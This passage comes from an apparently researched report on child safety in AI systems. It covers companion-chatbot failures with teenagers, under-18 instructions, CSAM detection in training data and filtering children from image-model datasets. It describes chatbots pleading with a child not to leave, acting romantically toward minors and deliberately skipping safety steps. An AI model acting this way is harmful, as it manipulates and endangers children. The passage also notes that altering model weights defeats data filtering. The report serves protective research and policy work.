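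The Reuters report is strong evidence that Meta's rules allowed this behaviour. It does not establish how many raters applied the passage, or how often a chatbot behaved romantically towards a child because of it.

### Tracing one unsafe reply

In an invented example, a 13-year-old tells a companion chatbot that her parents want her to delete the app. The chatbot replies that nobody else understands her and begs her not to leave. At least five things could have led to this reply.

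| Possible cause | How it could lead to the reply | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model learned from fiction how a possessive lover answers a partner who is leaving | A model trained without such fiction rarely replies this way, even after the same fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning examples | The developer used role-play conversations with clinging characters | The behaviour becomes common after this stage, but not if the developer leaves those examples out |
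| Ratings that reward engagement | Training favoured answers that kept people talking | The reward model scores this reply above a kind one that supports the parents |
| System instructions | They describe the character as devoted and jealous | The same model answers well under neutral instructions |
| Missing age check | The app treats the girl as an adult | The same message from a child's account gets a different answer |

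Outsiders can often test the last two explanations by changing the instructions or the stated age. Khoo and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 97.0% although the model, and therefore its training data, stayed the same. Testing the other three requires the training data, the reward model or copies of the chatbot from different stages of training, which companies seldom release.

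Khoo and colleagues compared two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model. When told to answer nothing irrelevant, Llama refused 92.6% of the questions and DeepSeek's version refused 22.4%. Both models had the same pretraining, so the gap must come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning may have made the model worse at following instructions in general rather than less careful with children.

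Garcia's complaint, which is weaker evidence, alleges that Character.AI's characters could behave sexually even when their creators had told them not to. If this is true, the creators' instructions did not cause the behaviour, but pretraining, fine-tuning or ratings could have.

The effect of training for engagement is harder to assess from outside. Xing and colleagues found that models with higher interactivity scores tended to score lower for age-appropriateness, as we would expect if training for engagement made chatbots less suitable for children. But a correlation across 47 models cannot establish how developers trained them, and interactivity was almost unrelated to the separate safety score.

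Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, which can help narrow down why a reply fails. Mock and colleagues found that 66% of replies failed when the chatbot missed a risk in its reasoning, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation required, and 14% when it planned every required step. In a small share of cases, the chatbot identified the risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. This behaviour could come from ratings that favour agreeable answers or from fine-tuning examples in which the assistant always respects the user's wishes.

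Even a complete investigation might not identify a single cause. Suppose the reply to the 13-year-old disappears if the developer either removes possessive lovers from the pretraining text or adds one sentence to the system instructions. The reply then depended on both the text and the absence of that sentence, so it makes no sense to attribute 60% of it to training data. Grok's sexualised images likewise depended on both training data and product decisions. Developers can more usefully ask which change would prevent the most harm, and how quickly they could make it.

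### Do special rules for younger users work?

The quickest change is often to tell the model that it is talking to a child and how to behave. Mock and colleagues wrote instructions based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, a published set of rules for how its models should treat teenagers. The instructions gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, encourage users to seek support from trusted people, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help.

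The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and all 18 chatbots improved. The effect varied greatly between types of failure:

| Type of failure | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

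The rules worked best against behaviour they explicitly discouraged. They did not help chatbots recognise a teenager who only hinted at suicide, and the rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. Some of the improvement was partial, as on emotional dependence, where the share of replies that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%.

The rules also made chatbots more consistent when a teenager resisted. When the teenager turned down an offer of outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the rules and by 1.6 points with them. The rules were less effective when a teenager kept asking for a mental health diagnosis, which still raised failures by 9.9 points.

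Two other tests support the general finding. Herlin reports that all 32 models in the KORA test scored higher when researchers told them the child's age. The average gain was 26 points, but only 14 on psychological and emotional safety. Arif and colleagues found that stating an age of 7 to 11 raised average scores by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. Part of that scale measured whether a child could understand the answer, so the original answers were not necessarily all dangerous.

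A developer can add such instructions in a day, without retraining the model, and so can a company that builds a children's app on somebody else's model. Given these test results, adding instructions is a better first response to romantic or clinging replies than filtering the pretraining data. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the instructions out. Developers can also train the behaviour into the model. Arif and colleagues, for example, had a language model criticise answers to children's questions, revised the answers accordingly and used them to fine-tune new models. Better training examples might help most with failures that instructions barely change, such as missing indirect signs of suicide risk, though none of these researchers compared the two remedies directly.

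These instructions also depend on the product having information that shows, or at least suggests, that the user is a child. When Arif and colleagues included hints, such as a mention of a school friend, but did not state an age, scores rose by 0.89 points, about half as much as when they stated it. In Mock and colleagues' study, the instructions gave the chatbot the simulated teenagers' ages, so the teenagers never had to pass an age check, whereas a real 13-year-old may have claimed to be 18 when she opened her account.

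## How well can abuse images be detected before training?

Developers have no quick way to remove what a model has learned from abuse images, so they need to find the images before training. Hash matching finds copies of images already identified as abuse, and classifiers estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. Several companies now run these checks on their training data, but no developer appears to have published what share of the abuse images in its data the checks find.

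### Matching known images

When LAION checked its dataset, it compared exact fingerprints, which cannot match altered copies. An exact fingerprint is a code computed from a file's data, so identical files always get the same code. If a website shrinks a photograph of a dog from 4,000 pixels wide to 800 so that its pages load faster, visitors see the same dog, but the file contains different data and its fingerprint bears no resemblance to the original's. Comparing exact fingerprints therefore can't show that two files are nearly the same.

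To make a simple perceptual fingerprint, software reduces the photograph to a coarse grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the one beside it. The dark dog, pale sand and bright sky stay in the same places when the website shrinks the picture, so nearly all of these comparisons give the same result. The software counts the differences between two fingerprints and declares a match if there are few enough. Tools such as PhotoDNA, which Thiel used in his audit of LAION-5B, take more elaborate measurements. According to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers who build on its models, perceptual matching can identify known material even after somebody has resized or compressed it.

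The operator of a perceptual tool must choose how much two images can differ and still count as a match. Allowing more difference catches more altered copies of the dog photograph, but eventually it also produces a match with someone else's picture of a dark animal on pale sand. An exact fingerprint has no such setting and almost never matches the wrong file.

Neither kind of fingerprint helps with a picture that nobody has listed. A new photograph of the dog, taken the next day from the other side, will match nothing, although any person would recognise the animal. Similarly, a new photograph of a child can pass both checks even if the child's earlier abuse images are on every list. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free software for online safety, identifies sexual extortion and generative AI as growing sources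 of new material. NCMEC offers companies a separate list of AI-generated CSAM, but a scan can find a copy of an AI-generated image, like any other, only after the image has reached somebody who lists it.

Hash matching probably suits training data better than it suits a messaging service. A web crawl gathers pictures that have been online for years, so police and hotlines have had more time to find them. Once an image is on a hash list, a perceptual hashing tool can also detect most reposted copies, which reduces the risk that a model will memorise the image.

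### Classifiers for new images

Developers train a classifier on images labelled as abuse or harmless, adjusting its weights until it gives the abuse images higher scores. The harmless images need to include adult pornography and ordinary family photographs, or the classifier may learn to give high scores to any image of a naked adult or a child. It scores each new image using visual features such as shapes and textures, and the operator flags everything above a chosen score. Lowering this cut-off finds more abuse images but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

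Most developers cannot lawfully use this method because it requires a collection of abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world. A company needs a partner with legal authority to hold them, usually a national clearing house or the police, and has to train its model under that partner's controls. A company without such a partner can combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. This substitute is likely to flag a photo of a toddler in a paddling pool and to miss abuse in which nobody is naked, and the company could not lawfully collect the images needed to measure how often it fails.

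Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Online platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use overwhelmingly name Thorn's or Google's. The makers therefore face little competitive pressure to publish their error rates, and outsiders cannot lawfully measure those rates. No maker had published a model card for a CSAM classifier until November 2026. A model card is the standard document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs.

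### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scanned far more training data for CSAM than any public audit has covered, but it took nine months for the results to become clear. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports connected with generative AI, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. In July, the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. For half a year, many readers mistook them for reports of AI-generated images.

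Bloomberg published the first correction on 29 January 2026, in an investigation that many other outlets also carried, including Bloomberg Law (*Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, 2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. An automatic tool had compared images gathered for AI training with a database of known abuse images, and Amazon had removed and reported the matches before training its models.

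This account replaced one alarming story with another, typified by Engadget's headline *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a letter to NCMEC in which the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn concluded that all the reports had flagged known CSAM. But Amazon had also told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced "a high percentage of false positives", though it did not give the percentage.

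Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon on 8 April. Amazon (2026) replied two weeks later that it had reported 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM from its AI training data in 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671. This is a precision of 0.40%, meaning only about one flagged item in 251 was CSAM.

The corrected figure of more than 4,000 confirmed items is much smaller than the original, but it is still over four times the number that outside organisations validated in LAION-5B. It also confirms that a private training collection can contain abuse images. However, the figure comes from Amazon's own review, and the letter does not explain how reviewers treated pictures in which they could not judge a person's age. Amazon also says it scanned for known CSAM, so its count leaves out any abuse image that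 was not in the database.

Amazon's annual figures suggest that the order of the steps mattered as much as the technology. Its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, also uses hash-matching software, supplied by Thorn, and people verify each match. Amazon and its subsidiaries filed 1,120,171 reports of suspected CSAM in 2025 and counted 26,500 as confirmed. Subtracting the AI training reports from both totals leaves 22,124 reports, all confirmed. Amazon withdrew 99.6% of the AI training reports. It told Bloomberg that it did not use Thorn's technology to scan training data.

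### A small error rate across billions of images

Amazon says only that it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. The false positive rate depends on the exact number, so the table shows results for three assumed totals, on the assumption that nearly everything scanned was harmless.

| Assumed number scanned | False positive rate | Harmless items per wrong flag | Items per confirmed CSAM |
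|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 billion | 0.055% | 1,800 | 460,000 |
| 5 billion | 0.022% | 4,600 | 1.1 million |
| 10 billion | 0.011% | 9,100 | 2.3 million |

If the true number was 5 billion, the tool correctly passed 99.98% of the harmless items but still raised more than a million false alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have needed to cut false alarms by a factor of 250, to 4,376, or one in every 1.1 million harmless items.

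The number of comparisons probably explains how hash matching, which is usually considered accurate, could go wrong so often. Suppose a developer compares 5 billion images with a list of 3 million fingerprints, about the size of the Internet Watch Foundation's, which makes 15 quadrillion possible pairs. If the tool wrongly matched just one pair in 10 billion, it would produce 1.5 million false matches. These figures are invented, and Amazon has not published its list's size or its tool's error rate. But Amazon's mention of a threshold suggests that it used perceptual matching with a wide tolerance, since exact matching has no threshold to adjust.

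People then have to review what the tool flags. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing Amazon's 1,098,047 flagged items would take about 9,150 hours, or five years of one person's full-time work. A company of Amazon's size can afford that, though money does not remove the psychological harm of the work. A start-up that trains on the same public web may not be able to afford it.

A developer needs more precision to report abuse images to the authorities than to remove them from its training data, because someone has to spend time on each report. If it only wants to keep the images out of its model, it can discard everything the tool flags without reviewing it. Assuming a dataset of 5 billion items, Amazon lost about 0.02% of its data this way, a trivial amount given that it removed 4,376 abuse images. Amazon could have kept its wide tolerance for deletion and used human review, or a second, stricter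 check, before reporting anything.

US law requires companies to report CSAM that they know about, and Techdirt notes that the fear of penalties for missing some encourages them to report too much. Amazon told Bloomberg that it over-reported to avoid missing any. It has since added filters that it says "substantially reduce" false positives, but it has not published a new false-positive rate.

### Reports that nobody could act on

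NCMEC complained about the content of Amazon's reports as well as their number. Fallon McNulty, who runs its CyberTipline, said Amazon gave "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. She was speaking to Bloomberg, whose story The Star republished in full as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Her staff had told Amazon that they could do nothing with the reports. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't even include the image or its fingerprint. Amazon funds NCMEC and holds a seat on its board, so NCMEC had reason to be reluctant to criticise it in public.

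A web address would have been the most useful detail. With one, NCMEC can ask the website or its host to remove the image, and police may be able to find out who posted it. In January Amazon said that, because of how it sourced the data, it did not have the information needed for an actionable report. By April it had identified addresses for confirmed items "where available" and passed them to NCMEC. So at least some of the addresses were recoverable, and some of the images may have stayed online for months longer than necessary. Developers can avoid this delay by storing each image's address when they download it, as the makers of public image-text datasets already do.

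The reporting form added to the confusion. It had one box for "Generative AI", which a company might tick because a user had made an abusive image, because a user had asked for one in writing, or because a scan had found an old photograph in training data. Pfefferkorn argued that NCMEC needed to change the form because nobody could tell these reports apart without further details. NCMEC replied that it was working on an update, and that it had only just learned of the false positives and was "very frustrated".

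Other companies search their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found possible CSAM, which they reported. Meta and Anthropic said they also scan their data. Meta did not comment on whether it had found any CSAM, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. Such checks seem to be fairly new for many developers. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, described "a big shift in the last year" in requests for help with cleaning datasets.

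### What NCMEC's total includes

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) was published on 31 March, three weeks before Amazon's letter to Grassley. It counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, out of 21.3 million reports of all kinds. NCMEC appears not to have revised that total. NCMEC's 2025 data page still gave 1.5 million after Amazon's retraction. That figure includes Amazon's 1.1 million, although the page describes those as detections of "potential" CSAM in training datasets.

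Without the retracted reports, the total falls from 1.5 million to about 400,000, which is about six times the 2024 figure rather than 22 times. The growth is still steep, but the 1.5 million is a poor measure of AI-generated abuse images because most of those reports came from mistaken matches on an online retailer's training data.

NCMEC sorts the remaining reports by what the company said had happened:

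| Type of report, 2025, without Amazon's AI reports | Number |
|---|---:|
| A user used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no written prompt | 145,000+ |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to say what kind | 133,000+ |
| A user uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
| A company found CSAM in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
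| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000+ |

These categories add up to about 330,000, somewhat less than the 400,000 left by subtraction, partly because NCMEC rounds its published figures. The 12,000 training-data reports are hard to reconcile with McNulty's statement in January that companies other than Amazon had made "a handful". She may have meant a small number compared with Amazon's million, or NCMEC may have classified more reports before it published its annual figures. The 12,000 reports reflect what companies told NCMEC, and its summary does not include how many NCMEC confirmed or how much data the companies searched, so the figure cannot be used to calculate a rate or compared directly with Amazon's 4,376.

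Companies are also poor at recognising AI-generated images in their own reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000, although the form had included that option since October 2023. This matters for training data because developers increasingly collect web pages that contain the output of other companies' models. A recently made abuse image is unlikely to be on any fingerprint list, and a company that cannot recognise such images as artificial may not realise how many its list-based scan misses.

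### OpenAI's classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the first model card for a CSAM classifier and offered the classifier free to approved organisations. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it on access-controlled data from past cases, which solved the legal problem that stops most developers. The classifier scores how likely each image is to show abuse. It separately signals whether the abuse may be AI-generated, which could help with the labelling problem above.

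OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that each flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Both figures describe the same improvement. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 10 showed abuse, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 10, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. The published percentages don't show either tool's actual precision, and they would be the same if it had risen from 1% to 2%.

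Three companies tested the classifier before its release. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video-making service invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results measure different things. The first is precision for only the most confident flags, the second depends on invideo AI's rules for banning users, and the third is recall for one type of image.

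None of the reported tests used training data. OpenAI's comparison covered images uploaded to ChatGPT, and results on other services may differ, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). The NCMEC data comes from past cases, and the three partners tested the classifier on their own services. ROOST notes that the model card explains why precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision in use. The main reason is how common abuse images are in each. The next table applies a hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate to three collections of a million images each.

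| Share of images that show abuse | Abuse images found | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half, as in a balanced test set | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. NudeNet, the collection of nude images that C3P audited, was close to the second row. Amazon's web data would be close to the third if the company scanned about 5 billion items. A classifier that works well for reviewers at an image-generation company could therefore overwhelm them with false alarms on a web crawl. Web data also includes material that users rarely upload to a chatbot, such as medical textbooks, museum catalogues and shop pages for children's swimwear, and the classifier's false positive rate on this material is unknown.

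The model card's most serious finding is a racial disparity in detection. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of the rest, so an abuse image tagged Black was two and a half to four times as likely to be missed.

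Nobody has established the cause of this gap. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the images tagged Black may have differed from the others in age, lighting or type of abuse. The tags are estimates that use US racial categories, and Rodriguez and colleagues object that these categories do not measure physical appearance. They also note that the gap will carry over to real use only if the test images resemble those the classifier would encounter there. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. A developer that relied on this classifier to clean a dataset would risk leaving in a disproportionate number of abuse images of Black children.

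Rodriguez and colleagues expect other CSAM classifiers to have racial disparities like those in OpenAI's, because researchers have found such disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. The makers of those classifiers have published nothing comparable. By disclosing the weakness, OpenAI has drawn criticism that its competitors avoid, much as LAION did when it published its dataset. The model card also describes weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

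The card calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detectors. ROOST has begun research into the detectors' accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote the 2023 Stanford and Thorn warning about image generators. Such tests could let developers compare classifiers before choosing one, but a test on case files or user uploads would not measure the false positive rate on web data.

### What each method misses

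The methods fail on different images, which is the main argument for using them together.

| Method | What it misses | Why it wrongly flags images |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprints | Altered copies, and every image not on a list | The list contains a mistake |
| Perceptual fingerprints | Heavily altered copies, and every image not on a list | An unrelated picture has a similar layout |
| Classifier | Abuse images unlike those it learned from | A lawful picture resembles an abusive one |
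| Human review | Everything the software did not flag | The reviewer misjudges a person's age or the context |

A sensible developer would start with exact fingerprints, which are quick to compare and rarely wrong, then use perceptual fingerprints to find altered copies. A classifier can then search the remaining images. The developer can delete everything flagged at any stage and send trained reviewers only the items it may have to report. A separate detector for ordinary pictures of children can add further protection, but it also removes a great deal of harmless material.

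Some companies already combine several of these steps. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes screening the training data for its video and image generators with hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by language models. Thorn sells hash matching and a classifier together for the same purpose. It also offers a text classifier, because image hashes can't detect written descriptions of abuse. For images that users upload, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes hash matching for known images and Thorn's classifier for new ones. None of these companies reports the recall of its combined system.

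Suppose, as an invented example of combining the two methods, that a dataset contains 1,000 abuse images, of which 600 are on fingerprint lists. Perceptual matching finds 95% of those, or 570, and leaves 430 for the classifier. With the recall that OpenAI reports for most groups, the classifier would miss between 42 and 67 images. With its recall for images tagged Black, it would miss 166. Hash matching narrows this racial gap because fewer images depend on the classifier, but it does not close it. The example assumes that the lists cover all groups of children equally well and that the 430 remaining images are no harder to classify than those in OpenAI's test. Both assumptions may be too generous.

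Because fingerprint lists keep growing, a company that scans a collection once and reuses it for several generations of models may keep training on abuse images that a new scan would find.

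## Does removing children from the training images prevent abuse imagery?

An image model can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, so a developer that wants to prevent abuse imagery has to remove lawful pictures as well as illegal ones. Creţu and colleagues describe a method called concept filtering, in which the developer removes every training example that shows a chosen concept, such as "child", so that the model does not learn to draw it. The developer can remove children, sexual content or people altogether. Each choice also removes CSAM, because every abuse image shows a child and sexual conduct.

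### Earlier filters and their costs

In 2021, OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data of a small open-weight model. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers collected several hundred million pictures from the internet and trained a classifier to find people in them. In a check of 1,024 images, the classifier missed no one. The researchers then tried to make the finished model draw people, but it never produced a recognisable person.

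Their check was too small to establish that no people remained in the data. With no misses in 1,024 images, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%, which could mean hundreds of thousands of pictures in a collection of that size. The model still could not draw people, so a filter may not need to be perfect, at least for a small model. The filter also made the model worse at drawing some things other than people. Its drawings of an orange triangle and a recycling symbol were worse than those of an equally large model trained on unfiltered data. Nichol and colleagues had not removed either symbol and suspect that the smaller dataset was the cause.

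For its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed sexual and violent images instead. It found that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, women appeared in a disproportionate share of the images that the sexual-content filters removed. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation.

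Stability AI also removed sexual content from Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to block one or the other, children or pornography, because a model that could draw both would be disastrous, according to *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022). Some users accused the company of censorship. Mostaque replied that no critic could explain why publishing a model with both would make sense, The Decoder reported.

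The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, with a filter that made fewer such mistakes. Later studies cited by Creţu and colleagues found that version 2 models could still produce sexually explicit images, so the filtering was also incomplete.

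Several large companies have pledged to follow Thorn's guidelines, which advise keeping children and adult sexual content apart. But nobody had tested whether removing children would prevent abuse imagery until Creţu and colleagues published their study in December 2025. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They tested removing children because a person under 18 is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct.

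### Finding every child in a dataset

A developer has to find pictures of children before it can remove them, and most age-estimation software looks only at faces. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test that counts any depiction of a person under 18, including drawings, statues and bodies without a visible face. Creţu and colleagues, who adopted this definition, explain that a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture as well as from a photograph.

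Two of the researchers labelled 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a Google collection of captioned web images. They labelled a picture "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18. They judged by apparent age, which many countries include in their legal definitions of CSAM. After discussing their differences, they still disagreed about 63 pictures. They labelled 16.9% of the others "child".

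Existing tools did poorly on this test. A commercial age estimator found 64.1% of the pictures of children, often failing when a face was hidden. A language model that read only the captions found 45.9%, because many captions don't mention the children in the picture. The caption of one beach photograph, for example, mentioned only a stranded whale. When Kireev and colleagues combined the tools, flagging a picture if either one did, they found 75.3% of the pictures of children but also wrongly flagged 8.2% of the pictures without children.

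Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on the same pictures and on 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of images in which software had detected a human face. The table gives the method with the highest recall in each category.

| Test set | What the detector used | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
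| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Combining methods finds more children because only one method needs to flag each picture, but the result also includes every method's false alarms. The best combination for CC3M included a long word list that also matched parts of words, so the list flagged captions with the word "celebration" because it contains "brat".

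The detector in *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) appears to do better, with a recall of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 24.4%. It uses a model that can interpret images to judge whether a picture shows a child. But those figures come from 1,364 pictures that the researchers chose from a Brazilian collection of Instagram posts, partly by searching the text for words about subjects such as childhood, school and family. Creţu and colleagues argue that this selection may make the detector look better than it is. Because Caetano and colleagues wanted to protect the privacy of real children, they set the detector to ignore cartoons and children whose faces were not visible. A developer trying to stop a model from learning what children look like would have to remove those pictures too.

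On 100,000 photographs from Open Images, another public collection, the detector's recall fell to 71.7%. It often mistook teenagers for adults, but some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the collection's labels, which described many adult women as girls. The 24.4% false positive rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included confusing pictures without children. The detector flagged only 15.4% of the entire Instagram collection, so its false positive rate there must have been lower.

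A filter with a recall of almost 94% still leaves many images of children in a large dataset. Of the 2,267,817 CC3M images that Creţu and colleagues had, about 41.9% showed people, and 16.9% of those showed a child, or about 160,600 images. Their chosen filter missed 6.1% of these, or about 9,800. In a dataset of 2 billion images with the same share of children, it would miss more than 8 million.

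The filter also removed many harmless images. It discarded about 617,000 images, or 27.2% of CC3M, but only about 151,000 of them would have shown children. The developer would therefore lose about three other images for every image of a child.

Running the filter is also expensive. At the speed Creţu and colleagues measured, one specialised chip would take about 94,000 hours, or almost 11 years, to check 2 billion images. They estimate that training early Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of chip-hours, so checking the data could take as much computing time as training the model. A large company could spread the work over hundreds of chips and finish in days, but smaller developers might not be able to afford it.

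### Training with and without children

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets, using CC3M and 34.3 million images from LAION-Face. This is far less data than a commercial developer would use. They kept everything else as similar as possible, including the order of the training examples and the models' initial weights.

The researchers used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM, pairing the concept of a child with "wearing glasses" instead of sexual conduct. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect whether a viewer recognises someone as a child. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

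The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need for at least a 95% chance of success. They calculated the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts as 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the success rate per attempt. A user needs 5 attempts if the success rate is 50%, and 299 if it is 1%.

Under one proposed standard, a developer chooses a very long period, such as 20 years, and requires that a successful misuse take at least that long. For someone who does not alter the model, this time is the number of attempts multiplied by the time each one takes. If each attempt took 10 seconds, 20 years would allow about 63 million attempts. To meet the standard, no more than about one attempt in 21 million could succeed.

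| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all images removed by the filter | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model, at most | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age without the filter | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age with the filter | 15.0 | 15.4 |

*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), published by the lead researcher's institute, reports that the filter made the target image, a child wearing glasses, harder to produce. On a seven-point scale, raters were more than two points less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed the target. But a user still needed at most 12 attempts to produce it, which implies a success rate of at least 22% per attempt. This was up to about ten more attempts than without the filter, which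 would not stop a determined user.

The target was easier to produce with the larger dataset, and Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective for industry models trained on billions of images. This is plausible, since a larger dataset leaves more pictures of children behind. But children also appeared in a larger share of the filtered LAION-Face images, about one in 48, compared with one in 170 for CC3M. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of remaining pictures from that of their share.

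The children who did appear looked about seven years older on average. One likely reason is that the filter missed teenagers more often than young children, as Caetano and colleagues' detector did. The researchers counted a picture of an apparent 16-year-old as a success in generating a child, so their results probably understate how much harder the filter made it to generate a young child.

Filtering gave no effective protection once someone could alter a model's weights, and further tests indicated that even a perfect filter would give none. Creţu and colleagues therefore conclude that current filters offer limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight ones.

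A perfect filter could still be useful for a closed-weight model. To simulate one, the researchers asked a model to draw a Pokémon character created after the model was trained. The unaltered model never drew the character in at least 100 attempts. This is encouraging, but 100 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%. Children also resemble adults much more than an invented creature resembles anything else in the training data, so a model trained without images of children might still come close to drawing a child.

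### Playgrounds and mothers

A model also uses pictures of children to learn about the people and places around them. To check whether removing these pictures had side effects, Creţu and colleagues prompted each model 50 times for images of a playground, a woman and a mother.

Filtering made the LAION-Face model worse at drawing playgrounds, but not the CC3M model. The researchers think this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in playground pictures are children's. Removing the children therefore removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so it probably kept enough pictures of empty playgrounds.

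The filtered models could still generate images of women and mothers, but raters thought the mothers looked older. Koltermann describes how the babies who had often appeared with the mothers were gone. The filtered LAION-Face model more often produced paintings or other artwork of women and mothers instead of photographs. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

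Some of these effects could have come from harmless pictures that the filter wrongly removed, so the researchers trained another pair of models with filters that made fewer such mistakes but caught slightly fewer children. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like artwork. With CC3M, however, the new filter made playgrounds rarer and made mothers look more like artwork, neither of which the original filter had done.

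A developer that relied on a general measure of image quality could miss these changes. On the standard measure that Creţu and colleagues used, filtering made a significant difference in only two comparisons. They expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to draw again, because more examples would remain, but they do not expect size alone to correct how a model depicts mothers. If a filter removes most pictures of mothers with babies but keeps those of mothers with adult children, the remaining pictures will show older women however many there are.

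### What a child in glasses cannot show

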